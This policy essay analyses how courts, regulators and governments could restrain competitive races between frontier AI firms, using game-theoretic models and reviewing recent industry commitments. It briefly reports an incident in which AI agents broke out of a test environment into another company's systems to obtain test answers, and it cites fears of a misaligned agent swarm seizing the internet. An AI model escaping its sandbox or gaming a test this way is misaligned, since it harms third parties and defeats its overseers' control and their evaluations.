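# How courts, regulators, standards bodies and governments can restrain races between AI firms across borders

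## Why AI firms race, and why borders make restraint harder to enforce

Frontier AI firms train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a handful exist, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, with Chinese developers some distance behind. Like firms in any industry, they compete for customers, investors and researchers. This competition becomes a race when each firm gains by reaching a capability or a market first, and so has reason to hurry or cut safety work. A firm in a race may want everyone to slow down, but it can still lose if it slows down alone.

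Courts, regulators, standards bodies and governments can offer such a firm a way out through a common rule, which is a limit or duty that binds all competing firms at once. Such a rule is hard to enforce partly because the firms, their computers and the people their systems harm are often in different countries, while a state's power to compel anyone mostly stops at its own border.

### The game between two firms

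Economists would call such a race a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up with a result they like less than one they could reach together. Suppose two firms face the same rule, that no model goes on sale before three months of safety testing. Each can comply or defect, meaning break the rule or withdraw from it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each pair lists Firm 1's payoff first.

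| | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Firm 1 earns more by defecting whatever Firm 2 does. It earns 5 rather than 4 if Firm 2 complies, and 2 rather than 0 if Firm 2 defects. Firm 2 has the same payoffs, so both defect and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 4 if both had complied. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone do not solve it, because a firm does better by breaking its promise even if it believes its rival will keep its own.

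The incentives change if large customers refuse to buy from a firm that skipped the tests while its rival ran them, so that a lone defector earns 3 instead of 5. Each firm now prefers to comply if it expects its rival to comply (4 against 3), but still prefers to defect if it expects its rival to defect (2 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or Stag Hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both firms comply and one where both defect, and which one they reach depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

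Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general condition. Let p be the probability that Firm 1 assigns to Firm 2's compliance. Let a be Firm 1's payoff when both comply, b when it complies alone, c when it defects alone, and d when both defect. Firm 1 should comply if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With the altered numbers, this becomes 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), so Firm 1 complies if it thinks the probability that Firm 2 will comply is above two-thirds. With the numbers in the original table, Firm 1 does not comply at any value of p.

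Real defection can mean taking staff and computing power away from safety work, releasing a model before the tests are finished, training a model in secret, or announcing that the firm is leaving the agreement. Rivals will hear about the announcement the same day and about the early release soon after, but they may never discover the thin safety work or the secret training. Askell and colleagues add that a firm can defect unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of its low spending on safety, and that a vague agreement may leave no clear breach for anyone to respond to.

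### Why the ordinary incentives may be too weak

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues, writing at OpenAI, think this is most likely because market forces, liability law and regulation have raised the minimum level of safety. Customers pay less for a product they know is dangerous, courts make its maker pay for injuries, and regulators fine the maker or ban the sale.

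For AI, they argue, each of these incentives is weaker. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, and the developer and the regulator may be unable to measure its dangers either. Much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would exceed what the company or its insurer could pay, which limits how much the threat of a lawsuit deters the company. Regulators often lack the detailed technical knowledge they need. AI companies can also relocate fairly easily, so a strict national rule may lead countries to compete to attract them, though the paper also cites research finding that such competition can raise standards. Responsible development becomes a collective action problem where the three incentives fall short and the firms would prefer a safer result.

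The argument assumes, as its proponents openly state, that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they do better than the first firm. If the same is true of AI, firms face less pressure to cut corners. Also, not every collective action problem should be solved. A price war hurts sellers but helps buyers, which is why competition law protects it. Askell and colleagues want firms to stop competing by spending less on safety but to keep competing in research.

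They name five factors that favour cooperation, each of which is a term in the inequality above. High trust means a high p, and a firm that lets outsiders check its safety work gives its rivals reason to raise it. Shared upside is the value of mutual compliance, which grows if customers will pay more for AI agents from an industry whose testing they believe in. Low exposure means that a firm loses little by complying alone. In 2018, for example, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, which left a careful front-runner with less to fear from being overtaken. Low advantage means that a lone defector gains little, for instance because a fine or a damages award cancels the profit. Shared downside means that mutual defection is bad for everybody, as when one firm's accident leads to harsh regulation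 of the whole industry.

In the assurance game above, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of restraint lowers the trust a firm needs from two thirds to one half. An institution can therefore encourage restraint by changing any of these payoffs, without having to make rivals like each other.

Repeated dealings also help, because a firm that cheats can expect retaliation later. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single-round game, with less time for reputation or retaliation to deter cheating.

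### What the firms say about it

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI firms published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI had just disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

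According to the statement, no company can hold back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Experts whom Nolan interviewed said the labs want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm of agents might do with greater abilities. By pacing he does not mean a halt to training. He means that firms take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three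 steps:

1. Each frontier firm gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Firms in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which, he notes, would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

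A single firm can take the first step, but the second needs cooperation across an industry and the third needs cooperation between rival states. The steps get harder as more parties have to trust each other.

In November, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The firm would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next generation. Amodei wants the law to require all companies at or near the frontier to wait roughly 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is behaving as the payoff table predicts, accepting a short wait alone and asking for a longer one under a law that also binds its rivals. The comparison is limited evidence, though, since Anthropic describes the 14 days as a trial and may have chosen a short period for practical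 reasons.

### Two doubts

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects the diagnosis. He argues that each lab already has an incentive to go at a safe pace, because people will not want agents that disobey them and firms face liability when their systems cause harm (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta delayed its Muse model by several months for safety and security work and did not ask its rivals to do the same. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly says that market pressure will hold companies to account (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

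There is some truth in this. The Muse delay is a case of restraint without a common rule. Amodei also believes that market-like forces can lead firms to improve their safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had won them over. He says those companies then took much more interest in the practice. But he still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

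Zuckerberg's argument works best for harms that customers notice and can punish. It applies poorly to the Hugging Face attack because the victim was a third party and the agents were running in an internal test, most of them on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Customers therefore had no purchase to withhold. The firm could still be held liable, but only after the damage was done, and liability works only against a firm that can pay.

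Zuckerberg also takes the race seriously when the competitor is foreign. In an August essay, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he wrote that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage US leadership. The two positions are compatible, since Meta's American rivals kept working while Muse waited. But in the second he concedes that lost time is harmful, and he applies the payoff table to countries instead of firms. Governments have talked the same way. President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while China's *Global Times* called the essay's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

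Other critics accept that a common rule would change the industry but ask who would profit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* contends that heavy regulation would strangle young companies while established ones could afford it, and that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is less hostile but also lists capture by powerful incumbents among the risks of frontier AI rules. Amodei's proposal would apply only to firms at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups but not those about to catch up.

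The collective action argument can hold even if this suspicion is correct, because a rule that profits an incumbent can also stop a harmful race. A rule's terms, especially its thresholds, its cost to a small entrant and who checks compliance, therefore deserve more attention than the motives of whoever proposed it.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Governments that agree a rule is needed must still work out whose rule applies and who can enforce it. International lawyers divide a state's authority into jurisdiction to prescribe (making rules for conduct), jurisdiction to adjudicate (trying cases about that conduct) and jurisdiction to enforce (compelling compliance by searching premises, seizing assets or arresting people). States often make rules and try cases about conduct abroad, but their power to enforce usually ends at the border, because one state's officials may not act on another's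 territory without its consent.

A firm headquartered in country A might train a model in a data centre in country B, and agents running on that model might later disable hospital computers in country C.

All three countries can plausibly claim the right to regulate the firm's conduct, because A is its home country, the training happened in B, and the damage occurred in C. If A and B have no rule about testing, the firm may have broken only C's law. C's courts may also be willing to hear the hospital's claim, depending on how C treats foreign defendants.

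Even if the hospital wins in C, it may struggle to collect. If the firm has an office, a bank account or paying customers in C, the authorities there can seize money or block sales. If it has none, the hospital must ask a court in A to enforce the judgment, and that court may decline. A fine imposed by a regulator in C is usually even harder to collect, because courts generally refuse to enforce another state's penalties. The training records that would show whether the firm skipped its tests are in B, which C's inspectors cannot enter. A's government has power over the directors but may be reluctant to use it against a national champion whose victims live abroad.

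The result can be an enforcement gap, where a rule forbids certain conduct but no authority can discover, judge or punish a breach. The gap also adds to the pressure to race, because a firm that expects to escape punishment in C has a reason to defect, and its competitors, knowing this, have less reason to trust it. If B later tightens its law, the firm may move its next training run elsewhere.

### Four questions for any tool

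Whether a tool can restrain a race under these conditions depends first on coverage, the share of competing firms it binds in practice. A rule that binds Firm 1 but not Firm 2 leaves Firm 1 with the table's payoff of zero.

The next factor is how likely anyone is to discover a breach in a given period. Anthropic's postponed training run shows how little outsiders may be able to see. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. It accepts that something probably moved, because Anthropic's stock-market filing had disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

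A firm that an authority catches breaking a rule can lose money, customers, chips or permission to operate. The firm will weigh that loss against the lead it gained, and it may think a fine that looks enormous to a regulator is worth paying to be first.

Speed is how fast the tool responds. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to greet another tree. In September he feared that within six to twelve months a misaligned AI swarm could be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He may be wrong about the date, but by the time a three-year lawsuit reaches judgment, the firm will have long since replaced the model in dispute.

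## How an enforced rule changes a firm's incentives

Suppose a firm can gain $1 billion by selling a model before it has finished the safety tests that a law requires. If the regulator has a one in ten chance of finding out, a fine of $5 billion will not stop the firm, because it expects to pay only $500 million. The fine has to exceed $10 billion. More generally, a single breach does not pay if

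q × F > G,

where q is the detection probability, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the breach.

A penalty that only takes back the gain fails this test whenever the firm has any chance of escaping it. In the formula, doubling the probability of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, F. In practice, F cannot exceed what the authority can collect, which is close to zero for a foreign firm with no local assets or customers. If an early release wins a lasting lead in the market, the gain, G, could exceed everything the firm owns when a court fines it.

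### Two firms that meet repeatedly

When firms compete for years, a firm that breaks the rule also risks losing its rival's restraint. In each period, a firm's payoff is T if it defects alone, R if both firms comply and P if both defect. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is today's value of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It is low if the firm is impatient or expects the race to end soon. Both firms comply until a breach is detected. From the next period on, both defect permanently, and the offender also pays a one-time fine F.

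A firm that always complies earns R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A firm that breaches once earns T now. With probability q the breach comes to light, and from the next period the firm earns P for ever and pays the fine. Otherwise nothing changes and it goes on earning R. Compliance is the better choice if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + d × {q × [P/(1 − d) − F] + (1 − q) × R/(1 − d)}.

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

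d × q × [(R − P) + (1 − d) × F] ≥ (1 − d) × (T − R).

The right-hand side is the immediate gain from cheating, and the left-hand side is the expected later loss. The same condition deters a firm that plans to keep cheating until someone notices, because the firm faces the same choice again each time it cheats without being caught.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Without a fine, the left-hand side is 0.6 × q × 2 = 1.2q, so the probability of detection, q, must be at least 2/3. With a fine of 5, equal to one period's profit from cheating, the left-hand side is 0.6 × q × (2 + 2) = 2.4q, so the minimum q halves to 1/3.

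The fine matters even more when firms give less weight to the future. If d falls to 0.4, perhaps because AI progress accelerates and the firms expect few further rounds, the condition requires q = 1.5 without the fine, which is impossible, and q = 0.6 with it. Askell and colleagues worry that fast progress would weaken retaliation, and in this example it becomes too weak to work without an outside penalty.

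This result assumes that the firms go back to racing after a breach, which harms the innocent firm and the public as well as the offender. An authority could instead keep the rule in force and rely on the fine alone. The condition then becomes d × q × F ≥ T − R, and at q = 1/3 the minimum fine rises from 5 to 10.

That larger fine works whatever the firms expect of each other, whereas retaliation, as in the assurance game, works only if both already expect compliance. A fine of 10 with q = 1/3 costs a defecting firm 2 on average, whether its rival complies or races. Defecting gains the firm 2 if its rival complies and, assuming a firm that complies alone gets nothing, 1 if its rival races. The firm therefore has no reason to race in either case.

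The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which can do as much damage as missed violations if they are frequent. Suppose there is no fine, but when both firms comply, each period carries a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm that ends the agreement. Compliance is then worth less, so the detection probability needed to sustain it rises from 67% to about 87%.

In a race, a breach may win a firm the whole future market, so the least realistic assumption is that it benefits the firm for only one period and that the next period looks like the last. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which a large prize goes to whoever finishes first. Developers who start safely and then copy their rival's last move do not make the outcome any safer, although that strategy often sustains cooperation in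 other repeated games. The results also hold if inspectors sometimes catch an unsafe developer and take away that round's income. Only the developers' speed matters when the prize is large enough, so a useful penalty has to take away the offender's lead.

### A shared danger and a single prize

The payoffs so far have been assumed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives the incentive to hurry from two features of the industry: a catastrophe at one firm would ruin them all, and only one firm can win commercial leadership.

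In the model, three firms pass through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a slower firm knows more about how to control AI when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra time raises it.

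Gan then asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a firm accepts the delay. This amount is the firm's hurdle. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole period.

When a common rule makes all firms wait the same month, one of them still wins the prize. The industry therefore loses only the monthly discount rate, r, which Gan sets at 0.25%, and this loss is the hurdle.

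A firm that decides alone has a higher hurdle for two reasons:

- It counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, which is one Nth of the loss that N equal firms would suffer together.
- It worsens its chance of winning the prize. The parameter κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry will be worth at the end. For one of N equal firms, a month's delay costs κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances.

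The month costs the firm r + κ(N − 1)π/N in all, while it counts only 1/N of the hazard that the delay removes. Multiplying the cost by N gives

racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's baseline has three firms (N = 3), κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. At that κ, a one-year lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A racing firm's hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The firm will therefore turn down many months of delay that all three firms would accept together.

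| | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five firms racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three firms, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three firms, common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

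The figures in the row for three racing firms are inputs to the model. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that racing firms spend 50% on research. The model can therefore show what a common rule would change if the race matched these assumptions, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the present race is.

The rule in the last row is close to a halt. At 0.06% of computing power, the takeoff ends after 69 months only because total computing power in the model doubles every six months, whatever the firms do. No government has proposed anything so strict. The 12-month limit is closer to what a legislature might pass, and it still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points.

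One firm's restraint achieves much less than a limit that binds all three. If a single firm cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from the binding limit. A voluntary agreement among the three firms to keep to the limit would not hold, because at 0.06% each firm gains by speeding up again.

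### Audits that leave speed free

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of safety controls and outside audits that six American companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so each firm's hurdle stays at 8.3%, and Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. Making its controls legally binding would still leave each firm free to choose its speed.

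Audits could still reduce the danger by making firms do more safety work. If every firm put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Racing firms would respond to the safer conditions by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the remaining computing power allows. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%. Gan also considers audits that make safety research more productive. In the cases where productivity rises, firms lose 26% to 34% of the safety gain by racing faster.

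The drop to 53.6% is slightly larger than the one a single firm achieves by almost stopping its research. But it is a generous estimate of the Accord's effect because it assumes a fivefold increase in safety spending, which the Accord does not require. The model also does not show how well the audits would work.

A mandatory audit during training would be a different tool, because it could halt training until the firm passed. The AI Futures Project imagines a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group judges that this would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan calibrates the model to that judgement, so the model doesn't independently support it.

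In Gan's model, the race slows under a common rule. It would also slow if every firm published its capability findings immediately, because no firm could then get ahead and all would choose the coordinated speed. Real firms publish late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

### How much depends on the inputs

Gan attributes most of the race to the contest for the prize, but the share depends on which of two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the catastrophe probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule brings. Gan also tries the other order, first making each firm count the full hazard its own research adds. That lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The two shares average 65%. The order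 matters because the two causes multiply each other. A firm that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large.

The 33% figure is encouraging for liability law, which tries to make firms pay for the danger they create. In the model, perfect liability would remove more than half of the risk even if the prize stayed the same. Actual liability is weaker, because a firm ruined by a catastrophe cannot compensate anyone.

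The results are weaker if the danger is smaller. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe for racing firms, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, which is still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. The contest accounts for 69% of the improvement if Gan removes it first and 20% if it is removed second, or 44% on average.

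If the risk of catastrophe from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes firms choose the 50% research share that Gan assumes, because discounting and the uncounted hazard would already push them to go faster. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of catastrophe between 5% and 10%, below this limit. Gan answers that the model describes a full-speed takeoff and so should use a higher number than a survey about AI in general. That is reasonable, but Gan's decomposition is of little use to someone who thinks even a full-speed takeoff carries a 5% risk, and a common rule could reduce that risk by at most five percentage points.

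Each firm in the model also picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it cannot respond to a rival's lead, or race early and slow down later. The calibration puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month race. A rule that slowed only those months might achieve much of the benefit at a lower cost, but the model cannot be used to test this. Gan's objective omits the revenue firms earn during the takeoff and the losses a catastrophe would impose on everyone else. The comparison also assumes that firms obey the common rule, with no secret breaches.

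### Breaches that stay secret

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models secret breaches between two rival countries, and the same reasoning applies to firms. Each side gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other side does not respond in time. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat's payoff falls to 1.0. The average payoff from cheating is therefore 3.2 − 2.2p, where p is the probability of discovery in time. This falls below the 2.5 from a joint pause when p is above about 32%.

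So inspectors can deter a breach without being nearly certain to detect it. But a party that cheats anyway, because it misjudges the risk or values the lead more than the model assumes, will still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence at the minimum level is therefore weak protection if a single successful breach would be disastrous.

Gan's parties also pay for the monitoring, and they will not pay more than they gain from the agreement. This limits how long the agreement can last. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret sprint takes less and less time. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader if it starts sprinting when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. As the sprint gets shorter, inspectors must find breaches faster, which costs more. In the example, the necessary monitoring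 becomes too expensive after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if its cost halves.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms would pace themselves without government intervention. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can sustain pacing but cannot both race permanently. At intermediate risk, either outcome can persist. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down while the other races.

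In the middle case, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their models. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them, after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival's later response cannot undo. Pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough.

Racing becomes more tempting the longer a rival takes to notice it. If we add a constant hazard of 0.9 to their formula and use the parameters of one of their examples, pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit. Racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, but up to 0.417 if it takes very long to notice. The evaluators in the first step of Amodei's plan would shorten that delay if they reported on unreleased models.

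Transparency does not help in the low-risk case, where firms race even if they can see everything. "Risk" in this model means risk to the firms' own profits, so a technology could be very dangerous to the public and still count as low-risk if its makers expected to survive the disaster. Inspection would then need to be backed by a penalty.

An older model seems to support secrecy over transparency. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the lower its safety level, the more likely it is to cause a disaster. The danger usually rises with the number of teams and with "enmity", which is how much a team minds losing to another. In most cases, it also rises when teams know more about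 capabilities.

For two teams with full enmity and capability ranging from 0 to 1.5, the formulas give a 25% probability of disaster if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The probability is 50% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 52% if everyone knows everyone's. With five teams instead of two, the probability when no team knows any capability rises from 25% to 70%.

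The two models differ on whether information helps because firms learn different things in each. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no rule to enforce and no second round, so a team learns only how close its rival is and whether cutting safety would give it an advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has broken an arrangement and can respond. An inspector could try to supply only the useful information by telling rivals that a firm has complied without disclosing how capable its unreleased models are. This would not be easy if the rule itself limits capability, because a finding of compliance would then reveal something about how capable those models are.

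### Sanctions that stop harmless work

A rule can also restrain firms that ought to go ahead. Han and colleagues model a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns more. Safe developers pay for precautions, while unsafe ones skip them and move faster. An unsafe developer that wins the race risks a disaster that wipes out its gains.

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, developers choose safety without intervention when the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if all were safe, but imitating one another leads them to skip precautions. Below 33%, the group does better by skipping precautions. Intervention is therefore needed only in the middle range, a conclusion that the later review *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) repeats.

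Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, which also slows the safe developers somewhat. This reduces unsafe development in the middle range of risk. An efficient punishment also reduces it in the low-risk range, where the group then loses innovation that was worth the risk. Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this loss, though they are usually weaker where intervention is needed. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when a technology's risk is still unknown, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

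The warning about over-regulation is fair, but the model overstates how much risk-taking is harmless. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. If it also harmed hospitals or bank customers, counting their losses would leave fewer risks worth taking. The model also has developers punish each other, and equally for every unsafe act. A regulator that can measure risk could limit its sanctions to the dangerous cases, for example by exempting AI systems below a capability threshold.

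### When a rule covers only some firms

In the repeated game, compliance lasts only if both firms find it worthwhile. Suppose the detection probability q is 1/2 and only Firm 1 can be fined 5 for a breach. Firm 1 needs q to be at least 1/3, so it would comply if its rival did. Firm 2 faces no fine and needs q to be at least 2/3, so it cheats. If the authority keeps fining Firm 1 for any breach, Firm 1 may keep obeying and lose the race, which gives it good reason to lobby against the rule or move abroad.

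Gan's model can be used to estimate how much covering each additional firm reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the rule holds covered firms to 0.06% research while the others stay at 50%. Adding up the hazards as Gan does, the probability of catastrophe is 75% with no firm covered, 61% with one, 39% with two and 6% with all three. Covering the last firm removes 33 points, more than twice as much as covering the first. Each covered firm multiplies the chance of survival, which starts at 25%, by about 1.56, so each adds more points than the one before.

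These figures don't account for how the uncovered firms react. When Gan lets them adjust to a single restrained rival, they slow down somewhat, which lowers the probability in that case from 61% to 57%. But when one of three evenly matched firms slows down slightly, its rivals speed up if the prize is less than three times what each firm would own anyway. In Gan's baseline, the prize is exactly three times that amount.

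The lead that covered firms have over uncovered ones also matters. In Gan's model of two countries, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months lowers the probability of global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, while a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, which stop when the leader pauses. The calculation assumes that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes the takeoff. If the leader paused for more than 12 months, it would lose its lead. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

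Partial rules can increase the total danger. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk can do this, and so can a delay in using new models for research, which resembles the legal waiting period that Amodei wants. Each lowers the leading country's own catastrophe probability but slows the leader late in the takeoff, when a racing follower with weaker safety research can catch up at a dangerously high capability.

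## Voluntary commitments and what can make them binding

The rules in these models apply to firms whether or not they agree, but so far the US government has mostly asked frontier AI firms for promises. Firms can make a promise within days, and firms from several countries can make the same one without waiting for a treaty. But a promise covers only the firms that sign it, and unless a law makes it binding, a firm that breaks it loses little except reputation.

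### What firms have promised

In July 2023, seven American firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models internally and externally, share information about risks and develop technology for detecting AI-generated content. Nine more companies later made the same commitments, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer joined.

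The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in May 2024, had wider coverage. The 20 eventual signatories included xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and three Chinese firms, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Each promised to publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the strongest Chinese developers, did not sign.

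President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 invites developers to submit models to federal agencies before release. The agencies test each model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies as a "covered frontier model", its developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*), and one early draft reportedly would have made the review compulsory (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The final text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in CBS News, *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*).

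As a modest reward, developers who take part can help choose the trusted partners. Five of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) already had testing agreements with a federal centre, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The order therefore probably changed little for them. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot tell which models meet it or whether a developer has skipped the review.

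### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's and AMD's chief executives and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. The Accord describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

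1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
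4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The Accord contains no penalties and, as Business Standard points out, names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the Accord lets firms define safety on their own terms. The AI critic Gary Marcus noted that it omits the slower pace several signatories had endorsed two weeks earlier (both in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*).

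A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticised the Accord's wording. CFIUS agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies "believe" that each firm "should" have the four layers, and the official argues that government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can prove them false (Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*). On the official's reading, the companies use "will" only to promise regular meetings about standards. This is slightly too harsh, because the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also includes the sentence "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is probably where a regulator would start if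 it wanted to hold a signatory to its word.

The promises became more precise on December 3, when officials met the companies again. According to a White House statement reported by Reuters, the signatories agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

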